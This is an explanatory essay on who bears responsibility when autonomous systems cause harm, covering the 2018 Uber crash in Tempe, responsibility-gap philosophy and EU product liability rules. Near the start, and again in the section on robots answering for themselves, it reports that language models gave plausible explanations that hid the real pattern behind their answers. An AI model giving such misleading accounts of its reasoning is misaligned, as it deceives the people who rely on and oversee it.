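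Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this problem in language models in 2023. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments that rarely mentioned the pattern.

Investigators can treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the robot says its route depended on the patient's position, they can change that position in the recording and see whether the route changes.

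### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert's paper, published in the journal *PNAS*, is mainly about American lawsuits over chatbots and social media, but it also gives an investigator a list of places to look. It divides the human choices behind a machine-learning system into five layers:

- **Objective:** investors and developers choose what the system optimises.
- **Training:** the developer selects the data and the architecture, and corrects the system's behaviour.
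- **Deployment:** a provider chooses the setting, the users, the warnings and the safeguards.
- **Use:** a user gives instructions and may follow or ignore the warnings.
- **Care after release:** users and operators watch for failures and act on them.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether a choice can be attributed to a particular party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear. The share is larger the more specifically the party intended the result. The maker of a loaded die chooses the number that comes up, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the range of possible numbers but is still responsible for foreseeable harm from an unlucky roll. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides.

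Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, maintains that a chain of human choices lies behind everything today's systems do, however thin it becomes. The chain would break only if a machine replaced its own objective with one that owed nothing to human input. This argument is persuasive but limited. Almost anything a machine does will be attributable to people in this sense, and the chain can exist even when no one is able to follow it.

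The emphasis on intention also fits omissions poorly, because nobody intends to leave tubing off a list of obstacles. Hilbert answers that a choice counts if it made that category of harm a foreseeable risk. In practice, an investigator will therefore spend more time on what people knew than on what they intended.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

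| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
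| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, when the car was doing 44 mph, and tracked her until the crash. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

The NTSB considered wrong labels normal for a system still in development. They were so harmful because of how the software used them. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object, which for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

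Even if the software had correctly labeled a person as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that they would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only if it had tracked the person continuously as a pedestrian and measured their movement.

Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its test drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The situation was new only to the software, because Uber had included jaywalkers in its driver training but not in the software's design.

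### The second before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, meaning that avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the driver to step in. The car gave no alert when the delay began.

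When the second was up, preventing the crash still required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had designed the car to sound an alarm and slow down gently in such cases, instead of softening the impact by braking as hard as the limits allowed. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had braked without the delay but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times higher, the estimated impact speed falls to 20 to 25 mph. An investigator who removed only the delay from the calculation would therefore underestimate the combined effect of the braking rules.

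The Volvo also had a factory emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, tested the car on a track, it also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

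After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radars' frequency and giving the brakes a rule. For the fourth step of an investigation, these fixes are useful evidence that a safer choice was feasible.

### The driver and her supervisors

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers note unusual events, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction at the time. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. An in-car camera recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds.

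Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the driver and made notes on the car's behaviour. Uber gave that job to the driver when it introduced the tablet, and this change let the company put more cars on the road. The driver now had to look away occasionally to make notes, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see the driver using a phone.

Uber could have used the cameras in its cars to check on its drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of Vasquez before the crash. They couldn't establish how often Uber made spot checks, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation.

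Hilbert's layers sort these findings as follows:

| Finding | Layer | Human choice |
|---|---|---|
| The car waited a second and then only slowed gently | Objective | Uber gave more weight to avoiding false alarms |
| The software forgot earlier positions and had no goal for people crossing mid-road | Training | Uber's developers designed the prediction this way |
| Factory braking was off | Deployment | Uber disabled it, and Volvo made this possible |
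| One person supervised the car | Deployment | Uber removed the second employee |
| The driver was looking down | Use | Vasquez streamed a show while on duty |
| Nobody noticed her habits | Care after release | Uber's supervisors rarely checked the videos |

Hilbert's scheme fits the case imperfectly in places. The rules on braking and prediction were ordinary engineering decisions, which have to be grouped with objectives and training data. The scheme also has no layer for the state of Arizona, whose insufficient oversight of testing the NTSB listed among the contributing factors, or for Herzberg, who crossed away from a crosswalk with methamphetamine in her blood. It does make it easy to see that Uber's choices appear at four of the five layers and Vasquez's at one.

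### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). KTNV's *backup driver in self driving uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that, under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

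Uber faced no criminal charge, and in March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case said there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

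The NTSB's findings did not determine any of this. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over the system. This person is usually the nearest operator, and blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it. Gujral (2026), in *Book Excerpt*, adds that companies or states may deliberately design systems so that this happens.

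Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although Uber had disabled one safeguard, removed another and relied on her to replace both. It had given her a job that people do badly. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar effect with AI advice, where people who had come to rely on direct answers were less able to spot even obvious errors. After 18 violations, Uber also had good reason to expect some drivers to look at their phones.

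But Vasquez could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Watching a show also goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention that affects anyone who monitors a machine for hours.

Uber's later software might also have prevented the crash. In the company's own simulation, it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Either an attentive driver or better software could probably have prevented the crash, so it traces back to both the driver and the software. The idea of a moral crumple zone describes the criminal outcome better than it describes Vasquez's part in the crash, though this doesn't settle how much blame she deserved.

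Suppose the hospital robot sends a nurse a dark picture in which the drip line is barely visible, and she approves the move while answering another patient's call. The log would show her approval as the last human choice before the harm. Unless the log also includes the picture and how long she had to look at it, investigators may never look beyond her approval for other causes.

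## Deciding who is morally responsible for an act nobody foresaw

Even a log of every human choice behind the torn-out drip line may not show whether anyone deserves blame. The nurse approved the move based on a dark picture while another patient was calling her. The engineer put the scanner at shin height with bed frames in mind. Both helped to cause the harm, but people can cause harm without being at fault, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Some philosophers expect learning machines to make such cases common.

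### Matthias's argument

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its usual name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. The people who make or operate a learning machine can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So none of them deserves blame for what it does.

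Matthias says the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and a user who relies on it accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay.

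In his account, programmers lose control gradually as their methods change:

| Method | What the programmer still settles | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Every instruction | Nothing |
| Logical rules | Facts and rules that people can read and correct | The order in which the program uses them |
| Neural network | The network's layout and its training examples | A readable record of what it has learned |
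| Learning during use | The method of learning | A finished version to test |
| Programs that evolve other programs | The conditions under which programs survive | The design of the final program |

When a robot works out of its maker's sight, the maker may also hear of a fault too late to step in. As the programmer's influence on the robot shrinks, the influence of its users and surroundings grows. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, because simple, checkable programs can't do jobs like exploring planets or managing traffic. He therefore expects the responsibility gap to widen until people change their moral practices and laws.

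### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion in 2007. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses at length his best-known case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow finds nobody who can be held responsible for the aircraft's actions as a pilot would be. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer, and if it could, sending it to war would put another being at risk, which is what the army wanted to avoid. Sparrow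 thinks the least an army owes its enemies is that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths", so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

A hospital could reason the same way and exclude learning robots from its wards. Whether it should do so depends on how much a person must be able to foresee and control to be blamed for what a robot does.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

People seldom foresee the exact harm they are blamed for. A drunk driver can't know beforehand whom the car will hit, or on which street. Nobody accepts that as an excuse, because the driver could foresee hitting someone.

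The delivery robot's makers could have foreseen that a heavy cabinet moving through a building full of tubes and cables would eventually run over one that its scanner can't detect, even though they couldn't have foreseen that it would pull out this patient's drip line on this night.

Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm depends largely on how broadly one describes it. If the description includes the patient's position and the place of the drip stand, nobody could have foreseen the harm and everyone has an excuse. But anyone who has built a machine could have foreseen that the robot might hurt somebody. A sensible description lies between these two, and one way to find it is to ask whether foreseeing the harm in those terms would have suggested a particular precaution. Someone who foresaw that the robot might catch something attached to a patient could have thought of testing it with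 tubing or adding a second scanner near the floor, whereas foreseeing only that it might hurt somebody would not have suggested any particular precaution.

Matthias dismisses statistical foresight too quickly in a footnote. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't help settle responsibility, because it doesn't rule out an error. Suppose the delivery robot pulls out a drip line once in a million deliveries, and its maker has 1,000 robots that each make 40 deliveries a day. The maker should expect one such accident every 25 days, or about 15 a year. It can't predict which patients the robots will hurt, but the chance of a year without an accident is only about one in two million.

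A hospital with ten of these robots should expect one accident in about seven years, while a nurse on a single shift has almost no reason to expect one. The maker can therefore foresee the harm much better than the people who are there when it happens. Foreseeing harm doesn't automatically make the maker blameworthy. Vaccine makers also know that a few people will react badly, and they may still be right to sell the vaccine. But the robot's maker can't claim that it couldn't have known, and has to show that the risk was worth taking.

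### Choosing to release the robot

Somebody decided to put the robot on the ward, even though nobody chose its path over the drip line. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) separates two things people may mean when they call a machine's behaviour unforeseeable. The first is that nobody can predict what it will do at all. This is harmless in a chess program, but anyone who sends out an armed robot that unpredictable is reckless, and is responsible if it kills the wrong people. The second is that a well-tested machine still carries some risk of harm. In that case, the people who use it know about the risk, or ought to, and are often responsible for taking it.

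An officer who knows that nobody can predict the aircraft's choice of targets already does wrong by sending it out, and deserves blame for that. This is a serious problem for Sparrow's argument, which remains convincing only for a weapon that careful people have tested thoroughly and that still, very rarely, commits an atrocity.

Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. For most robots, though, the decision to sell is the main issue. The hospital has an alternative, since porters carried its medicines before the robot came.

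He also overestimated how much control makers have to give up, because he thought useful machines would have to keep learning while they worked. Makers can instead stop the learning before release, test the finished policy, and add a speed cap or a runtime supervisor. If they let the robot learn on the ward anyway, they can be held responsible for that choice too.

Suppose the managers of two hospitals introduce the same robot with the same carelessness, but a patient happens to fall in only one of them. Most people would blame that hospital's manager more. Philosophers call this moral luck. If blame ought to depend only on how people behaved, the harm adds nothing to what the manager already deserved, and Matthias is right in the narrow sense that nobody deserves further blame for the robot's act. But the same puzzle arises with two drunk drivers when only one of them hits somebody, so learning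 machines didn't create it.

### Robots as partners or as tools

Once blame rests on choices made beforehand, people need some idea of the duties each person involved with the robot had. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, suggests treating the robot as the junior partner in a collaboration. In his view, robots such as automated cars do act, but not independently of the people who start, supervise and manage them. To find who is responsible, he asks who was supervising the robot, who could have stopped it, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to watch it, and who understood at least roughly how it worked.

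In the corridor example, these questions have different answers. The nurse could have stopped the robot, but its makers understood it far better. The robot was following the hospital's preference for fast deliveries, and nobody was well placed to watch it.

Köhler accepts that robots act under supervision but doubts that they act *together* with people, since this takes abilities that current robots probably lack. He compares them to trained animals that people use as tools. A police dog also acts by itself, and nobody thinks its bites leave a gap in responsibility. Its trainer must prepare it for the job, make sure a handler can control it, and warn the handler about the dangers. The handler must keep it away from bystanders and not use it where the risk is too high. Köhler would hold robot makers to stricter rules than dog trainers, because they have much more control over how a robot turns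 out. He also argues that a 5% chance of hurting a bystander is morally the same whether it comes from a dog or from a machine that behaves randomly.

Köhler's comparison is more useful to a hospital because it gives the makers and managers duties they can carry out before anything goes wrong. Nyholm's questions show more clearly that the person who could have pressed the stop button may have understood the robot least.

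### Changing the facts of the case

How much blame the drip line accident justifies depends heavily on details that an onlooker in the corridor couldn't see:

| Why the robot crossed the line | What people could have known | Who may deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| A manager ignored a nurse's report that the robot had dragged a cable | This very fault | The manager, a good deal |
| The makers never tested it with tubing | Hospitals are full of tubing | The makers, for carelessness |
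| It learned from night staff that cables are safe to cross | A robot that learns on a ward can learn bad habits | Whoever allowed the learning without checks, but hardly the night staff |
| It passed 300 trials with tubing, then missed one line | A small risk remained | Probably nobody, if the risk was worth taking |
| Its camera detected every kind of tubing on the market, but not one that came out last week | Nothing that pointed to this problem | Nobody, the first time |

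The robot that learns from night staff is the closest to the cases that worried Matthias, but it isn't hard to find someone to blame for what it did. It is less clear that anyone is to blame in the cases lower in the table, where the robot needn't have learned anything on the ward. An ordinary bed with a well-tested brake could also injure a patient without anyone being to blame. People avoid blame in these cases because they took enough care, and it is harder to say how much care is enough when the machine learns.

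An unforeseen fault also excuses people only until they learn of it. Once the hospital knows that the camera misses the new tubing, a manager who leaves the robots running has no excuse for the next accident.

### Whether a harm needs a culprit

Köhler calls the blameless cases accidents and sees no responsibility gap in them, because nobody ought to be responsible for a true accident. A gap exists only when somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is. Matthias says much the same about older technology. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars rover because of a sandstorm and a long signal delay, nobody is to blame and society shares the cost.

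Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller extend this reasoning to weapons. According to The Gradient, they argue that if engineers correctly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, nobody is to blame when it collapses in heavy traffic during the worst rain in 1,000. They would therefore permit military robots that endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, if the risk is also as low as technology allows. Some of these robots would still kill people without anyone being to blame.

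Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. Saying that nobody is to blame as long as everyone took reasonable care assumes that this disagreement has been settled. The objection also applies to the table, because 300 trials excuse the makers only if 300 is enough, and somebody has to justify that number.

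Other philosophers doubt that it matters much if nobody is to blame. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), Peter Königs thinks that existing institutions can handle the uncertainty, and Daniel Tigard emphasises a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. This is fairly convincing in the case of the drip line. The patient needs treatment, an explanation, perhaps money, and some assurance that it won't happen to the next patient, and the hospital can provide all of these without finding someone to blame.

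It is less convincing for the bombed soldiers, whose families may want a court to condemn somebody. The philosopher John Danaher predicts that people will keep wanting to punish someone even when no one deserves it, and may blame a scapegoat. In a hospital this would probably be the nurse, in the role that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Even if philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame for an accident, the hospital still has to protect her from being blamed for it.

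### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. The examples and remedies here apply their distinctions to the delivery robot:

| What is missing | Main causes | In the hospital | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | Many contributors, unpredictable behaviour | Maker, hospital and nurse each have a genuine excuse | An agreed standard of care before release |
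| Moral accountability: people who can explain their actions to one another | Opaque software, trade secrets | The nurse can't tell the patient why the robot moved | Logs, and staff who can read them |
| Public accountability: officials who can explain themselves to the public | Public bodies leave decisions to private software firms | A public hospital can't tell inspectors how the robot weighs risks | A contract that makes the firm disclose this |
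| Active responsibility: people who see and carry out their duty to prevent harm | Unclear roles, poor training, pressure from superiors | Engineers think tubing is the hospital's problem | Named duties, and time to carry them out |

Any of these responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced harms with many contributors and no culprit long before they used AI. The gaps also affect one another, because engineers who expect to always have an excuse have less reason to prevent harm.

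A remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. A compensation scheme, for example, can pay the patient without anyone finding out what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both the belief that the gap can't be closed, which they attribute to Matthias, and the belief that one new tool or law will close it.

One proposal is to design the robot and the organisation around it for "meaningful human control". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that this has two conditions. First, the system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. Second, at least one person involved in designing or operating it must understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. With its original scanner, the delivery robot fails the first condition,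 because it would take the same route even if the nurses didn't care about drip lines.

### Duties that people can assign

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) rejects the idea that technology alone could create a responsibility gap. Companies, regulators and the public all influence what engineers build, so an uncontrollable robot would result from human decisions. She also separates two decisions that Matthias and Sparrow treat as one. A society might accept machines that nobody can control and still hold particular people responsible for them. Johnson sees good reason to do so, because it keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

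This argument works well against the claim that nobody *can* be accountable, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. A hospital could make its newest porter accountable for everything the robots do, which would be clear and enforceable but grossly unfair. Johnson treats accountability as the real issue, while Matthias is mostly concerned with whether it is just to blame people, so both could be right.

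She also describes attempts to weaken the link between responsibility and control. Santoro and colleagues argued in 2008 that people are often responsible for things they couldn't control, citing legal liability without fault. Nagenborg and colleagues held that answering for one's products is part of being an engineer. These practices show that society can fairly ask people to pay or explain, but not that those people did anything wrong.

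For the cases in between, Baum and colleagues argue that whoever puts an AI agent to work owes an explanation for what it does, whether or not they are at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. Their example is a researcher whose software agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she had to approve each reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, so she writes rules in advance, says when it must ask her, and later inspects what it did and revises the rules.

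A hospital manager who sets rules for delivery robots is in much the same position. If a robot then pulls out a drip line and nobody could have prevented it, the manager doesn't deserve blame but still owes the patient an honest account of why the robot was there and what the rules were. Unlike the newest porter, the manager had some power over both. The approach could still fail if the rules look thorough on paper but barely affect the robot, an illusion of control that Baum and colleagues discuss as an objection.

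### Incentives in place of blame

Some would stop looking for a guilty person. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that physical and social causes determine everything people do, so it is hard to call anyone responsible except in a very weak sense. He thinks people want blame to improve behaviour, which they can do directly through education, supportive surroundings, and penalties where penalties help. On this view, when a robot goes wrong, people should ask which incentives would prevent a repetition. Making designers pay may be useful even when they took every precaution.

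The hospital could follow this advice without settling what anyone deserves. It would still need most of the investigation, because an incentive works only on someone who can change the outcome, and fining the nurse, for example, would not make the robot's camera work better in the dark.

Assigning responsibility by incentives alone could also allow unjust penalties. Dismissing a blameless engineer might frighten all the others into testing more carefully, but it would be unjust to the engineer, and it is difficult to say why without some idea of what people deserve. Hooker does require that people's autonomy be respected throughout, which may rule out some penalties of this kind. He doesn't explain how large a penalty a blameless person may have to bear.

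### Robots that answer for themselves

A few writers would hold the robot itself responsible if it were sophisticated enough. The Gradient's article argues that a robot can't work well among people unless it learns from their criticism. To do this, it would need what the article calls "machine guilt", a state that represents the robot's wrongdoing and how serious it was, and leads the robot to change its later behaviour. The state needn't involve any feeling. On this view, blame is appropriate when the wrongdoer can recognise the wrong, admit it and improve. A robot with machine guilt could do all of that within its own field of work, so it would deserve blame there.

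The article admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them about a mistake, without any punishment, which weakens its case considerably. A robot would lose nothing by apologising. Engineers already correct a robot's errors by retraining it, and nobody thinks of retraining as justice for the victim.

Hooker uses a different test for whether a machine is an agent, which is whether people can routinely explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. Robots with language models can now produce such explanations, but given the findings of Turpin and colleagues, fluent reasons are weak evidence that the robot acted on them.

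Even if a robot deserved blame, people could still share it. A parent who hands a teenager the keys to a car with bad brakes is at fault however badly the teenager drives. If courts or hospitals began to blame robots, they would have to make sure that the companies behind the robots didn't escape blame.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and try to prove that a gap must open. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and they require any fair division of responsibility for an outcome to meet four conditions:

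- Only those who affected the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops of influence that contain at least one person and one machine. For example, the delivery robot asks a nurse a question, the nurse answers, and the robot's next move changes what she sees. For each machine in the loop, let *x* be the proportion of its actions that its supervisor wouldn't approve, and let *e* measure, from 0 to 1, how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiply the two, and let Λ be the smallest result among the machines. The proof then takes four steps:

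1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can receive a share.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the machines do is hidden from everyone else.
3. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. The shares have to add up to 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, or in other words if Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

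In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so a tenth is left over. Audits and committees don't change this. Greater transparency helps only if it lowers Λ by making the machines less independent. Without a loop, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the machines are.

The proof also assumes that the influences around the loop settle into a stable pattern, and that each machine's policy is roughly a mixture of what a person would do and what the machine prefers. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through a clinical example with a physician, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender. The two machines score 0.255 and 0.175, so Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold. An imaginary trading system comes close to the threshold, at 0.621. They also simulated 3,000 random groups and confirmed that the computer model matched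 the mathematics, but none of the scores comes from a real system.

The delivery robot is far below the threshold. The robot and one nurse form a loop of two, so Λ would have to exceed 0.5. Since *e* can't be more than 1, the nurse would have to disapprove of more than half of what the robot did, and the hospital would have withdrawn it long before then. A trading program might pass the threshold if its owners tolerated strange decisions because it makes money.

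A bigger problem is that the four conditions can conflict even when no machine is involved. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires. If the stranger dies, the man is entirely to blame. But he could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the condition on foresight limits his share of the blame to a sixth, and nobody else can take the other five-sixths. The conditions would conflict in the same way for almost every rare accident, including one where a robot pulls out a drip line once in a million deliveries. To prove that a fair division exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is false in cases like these.

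The step that limits foresight to 1 − Λ is also doubtful, because people who can't predict a machine's exact act may still be able to predict the kind of harm it will cause. Suppose a completely independent robot picks at random from ten routes, nine of which cross a tube. Λ is 1, so by this step nobody could foresee the outcome at all. But anyone who knows the corridor can be 90% sure that the robot will cross a tube, even though nobody can predict which route it will take.

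Responsibility may not come in shares that add up to 1, either. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. One could also follow Köhler and treat part of a harm as an accident. So a hospital has little reason to conclude from the theorem that its robots have made fair blame impossible.

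### How people assign blame in practice

Experiments show whom people blame, which may differ from whom they should blame. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 40 students played a game that required finding at least seven objects. They all succeeded, but a humanoid robot called Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many students argued with it, and afterwards 65% held it at least partly accountable, according to The Gradient. None said this of a vending machine, and most considered a human fully accountable. With so few participants, the true figure for the robot could easily be between 50% and 80%.

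The researchers were secretly controlling Robovie from another room, so it hadn't decided anything itself. But 71% of the players believed that it was acting by itself. Those who blamed it were therefore responding to how it appeared, and they didn't notice the people who had actually cheated them.

The Robovie study didn't ask players to divide blame between the robot and the people behind it. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) came closer by asking participants about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. People might judge a nurse who shares decisions with a delivery robot in a similar way.

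Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a 2025 study by Hyungrae Noh, which found that ordinary people often regard AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious. The study also found that they spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

Such findings can't settle who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, what they could have done and how much care they took. Participants may be wrong about all of these, as Robovie's players were. A large majority could blame the nurse simply because she came last in the story. Surveys are still a useful check on philosophers, who often appeal to what "we" would say about a case without asking anyone. They can also help a hospital decide how to present its findings about an accident. If readers are likely to blame the nurse, the report should begin with the dark picture she saw.

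## Meeting the legal duties of makers and operators

If a robot pulls out a patient's drip line, the patient may need more treatment and lose weeks of wages, whether or not anyone is to blame. Courts and legislators can decide who pays for these losses without establishing who foresaw the accident. The rule they choose determines what the patient has to prove and which precautions the robot's maker has a reason to take.

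### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. The court asks whether a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

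*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a second scanner near the floor would add €400 to the price of each delivery robot. A robot makes 40 deliveries a day for five years, or 73,000 in all, and without the scanner it pulls out a drip line once in a million deliveries, so *P* is about 0.073. If the average injury costs €20,000, the expected loss is €1,460 per robot, and leaving the scanner out is negligent. If the average injury costs €2,000, the expected loss is €146, so leaving the scanner out is reasonable and the patient gets no compensation.

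The test works only if somebody could have estimated *P*. A maker with no reason to think of tubing on the floor would have put *P* close to zero. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reached its decision.

Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. The maker then pays even if it took reasonable care. In the example, a maker that expects to pay €1,460 in compensation per robot will fit the €400 scanner without a court requiring it, while one that expects to pay €146 will leave the scanner out and compensate the few patients its robots hurt. A well-informed maker therefore takes the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence. But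 under negligence the patients bear the cost of the remaining accidents, while under strict liability the maker bears it and passes it on to hospitals in the price.

Strict liability doesn't cover every injury. A court may decide that a robot that hurts one patient in a million deliveries is as safe as people can reasonably expect. If so, the robot isn't defective and the maker owes nothing.

### The EU's new product liability rules

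The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so two identical robots on the same ward may come under different laws.

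Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that sells a navigation model to a robot's maker can therefore be liable alongside the maker if the model makes the robot defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. According to one of the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The maker of a learning robot therefore can't use the robot's unpredictability as an excuse.

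The directive also extends the period for which a manufacturer is responsible for its product. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, the court considers how safe the product was when that control ended. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates or if it authorises other people's changes. Most robot manufacturers will want to be able to supply updates for years, because they need them to fix faults.

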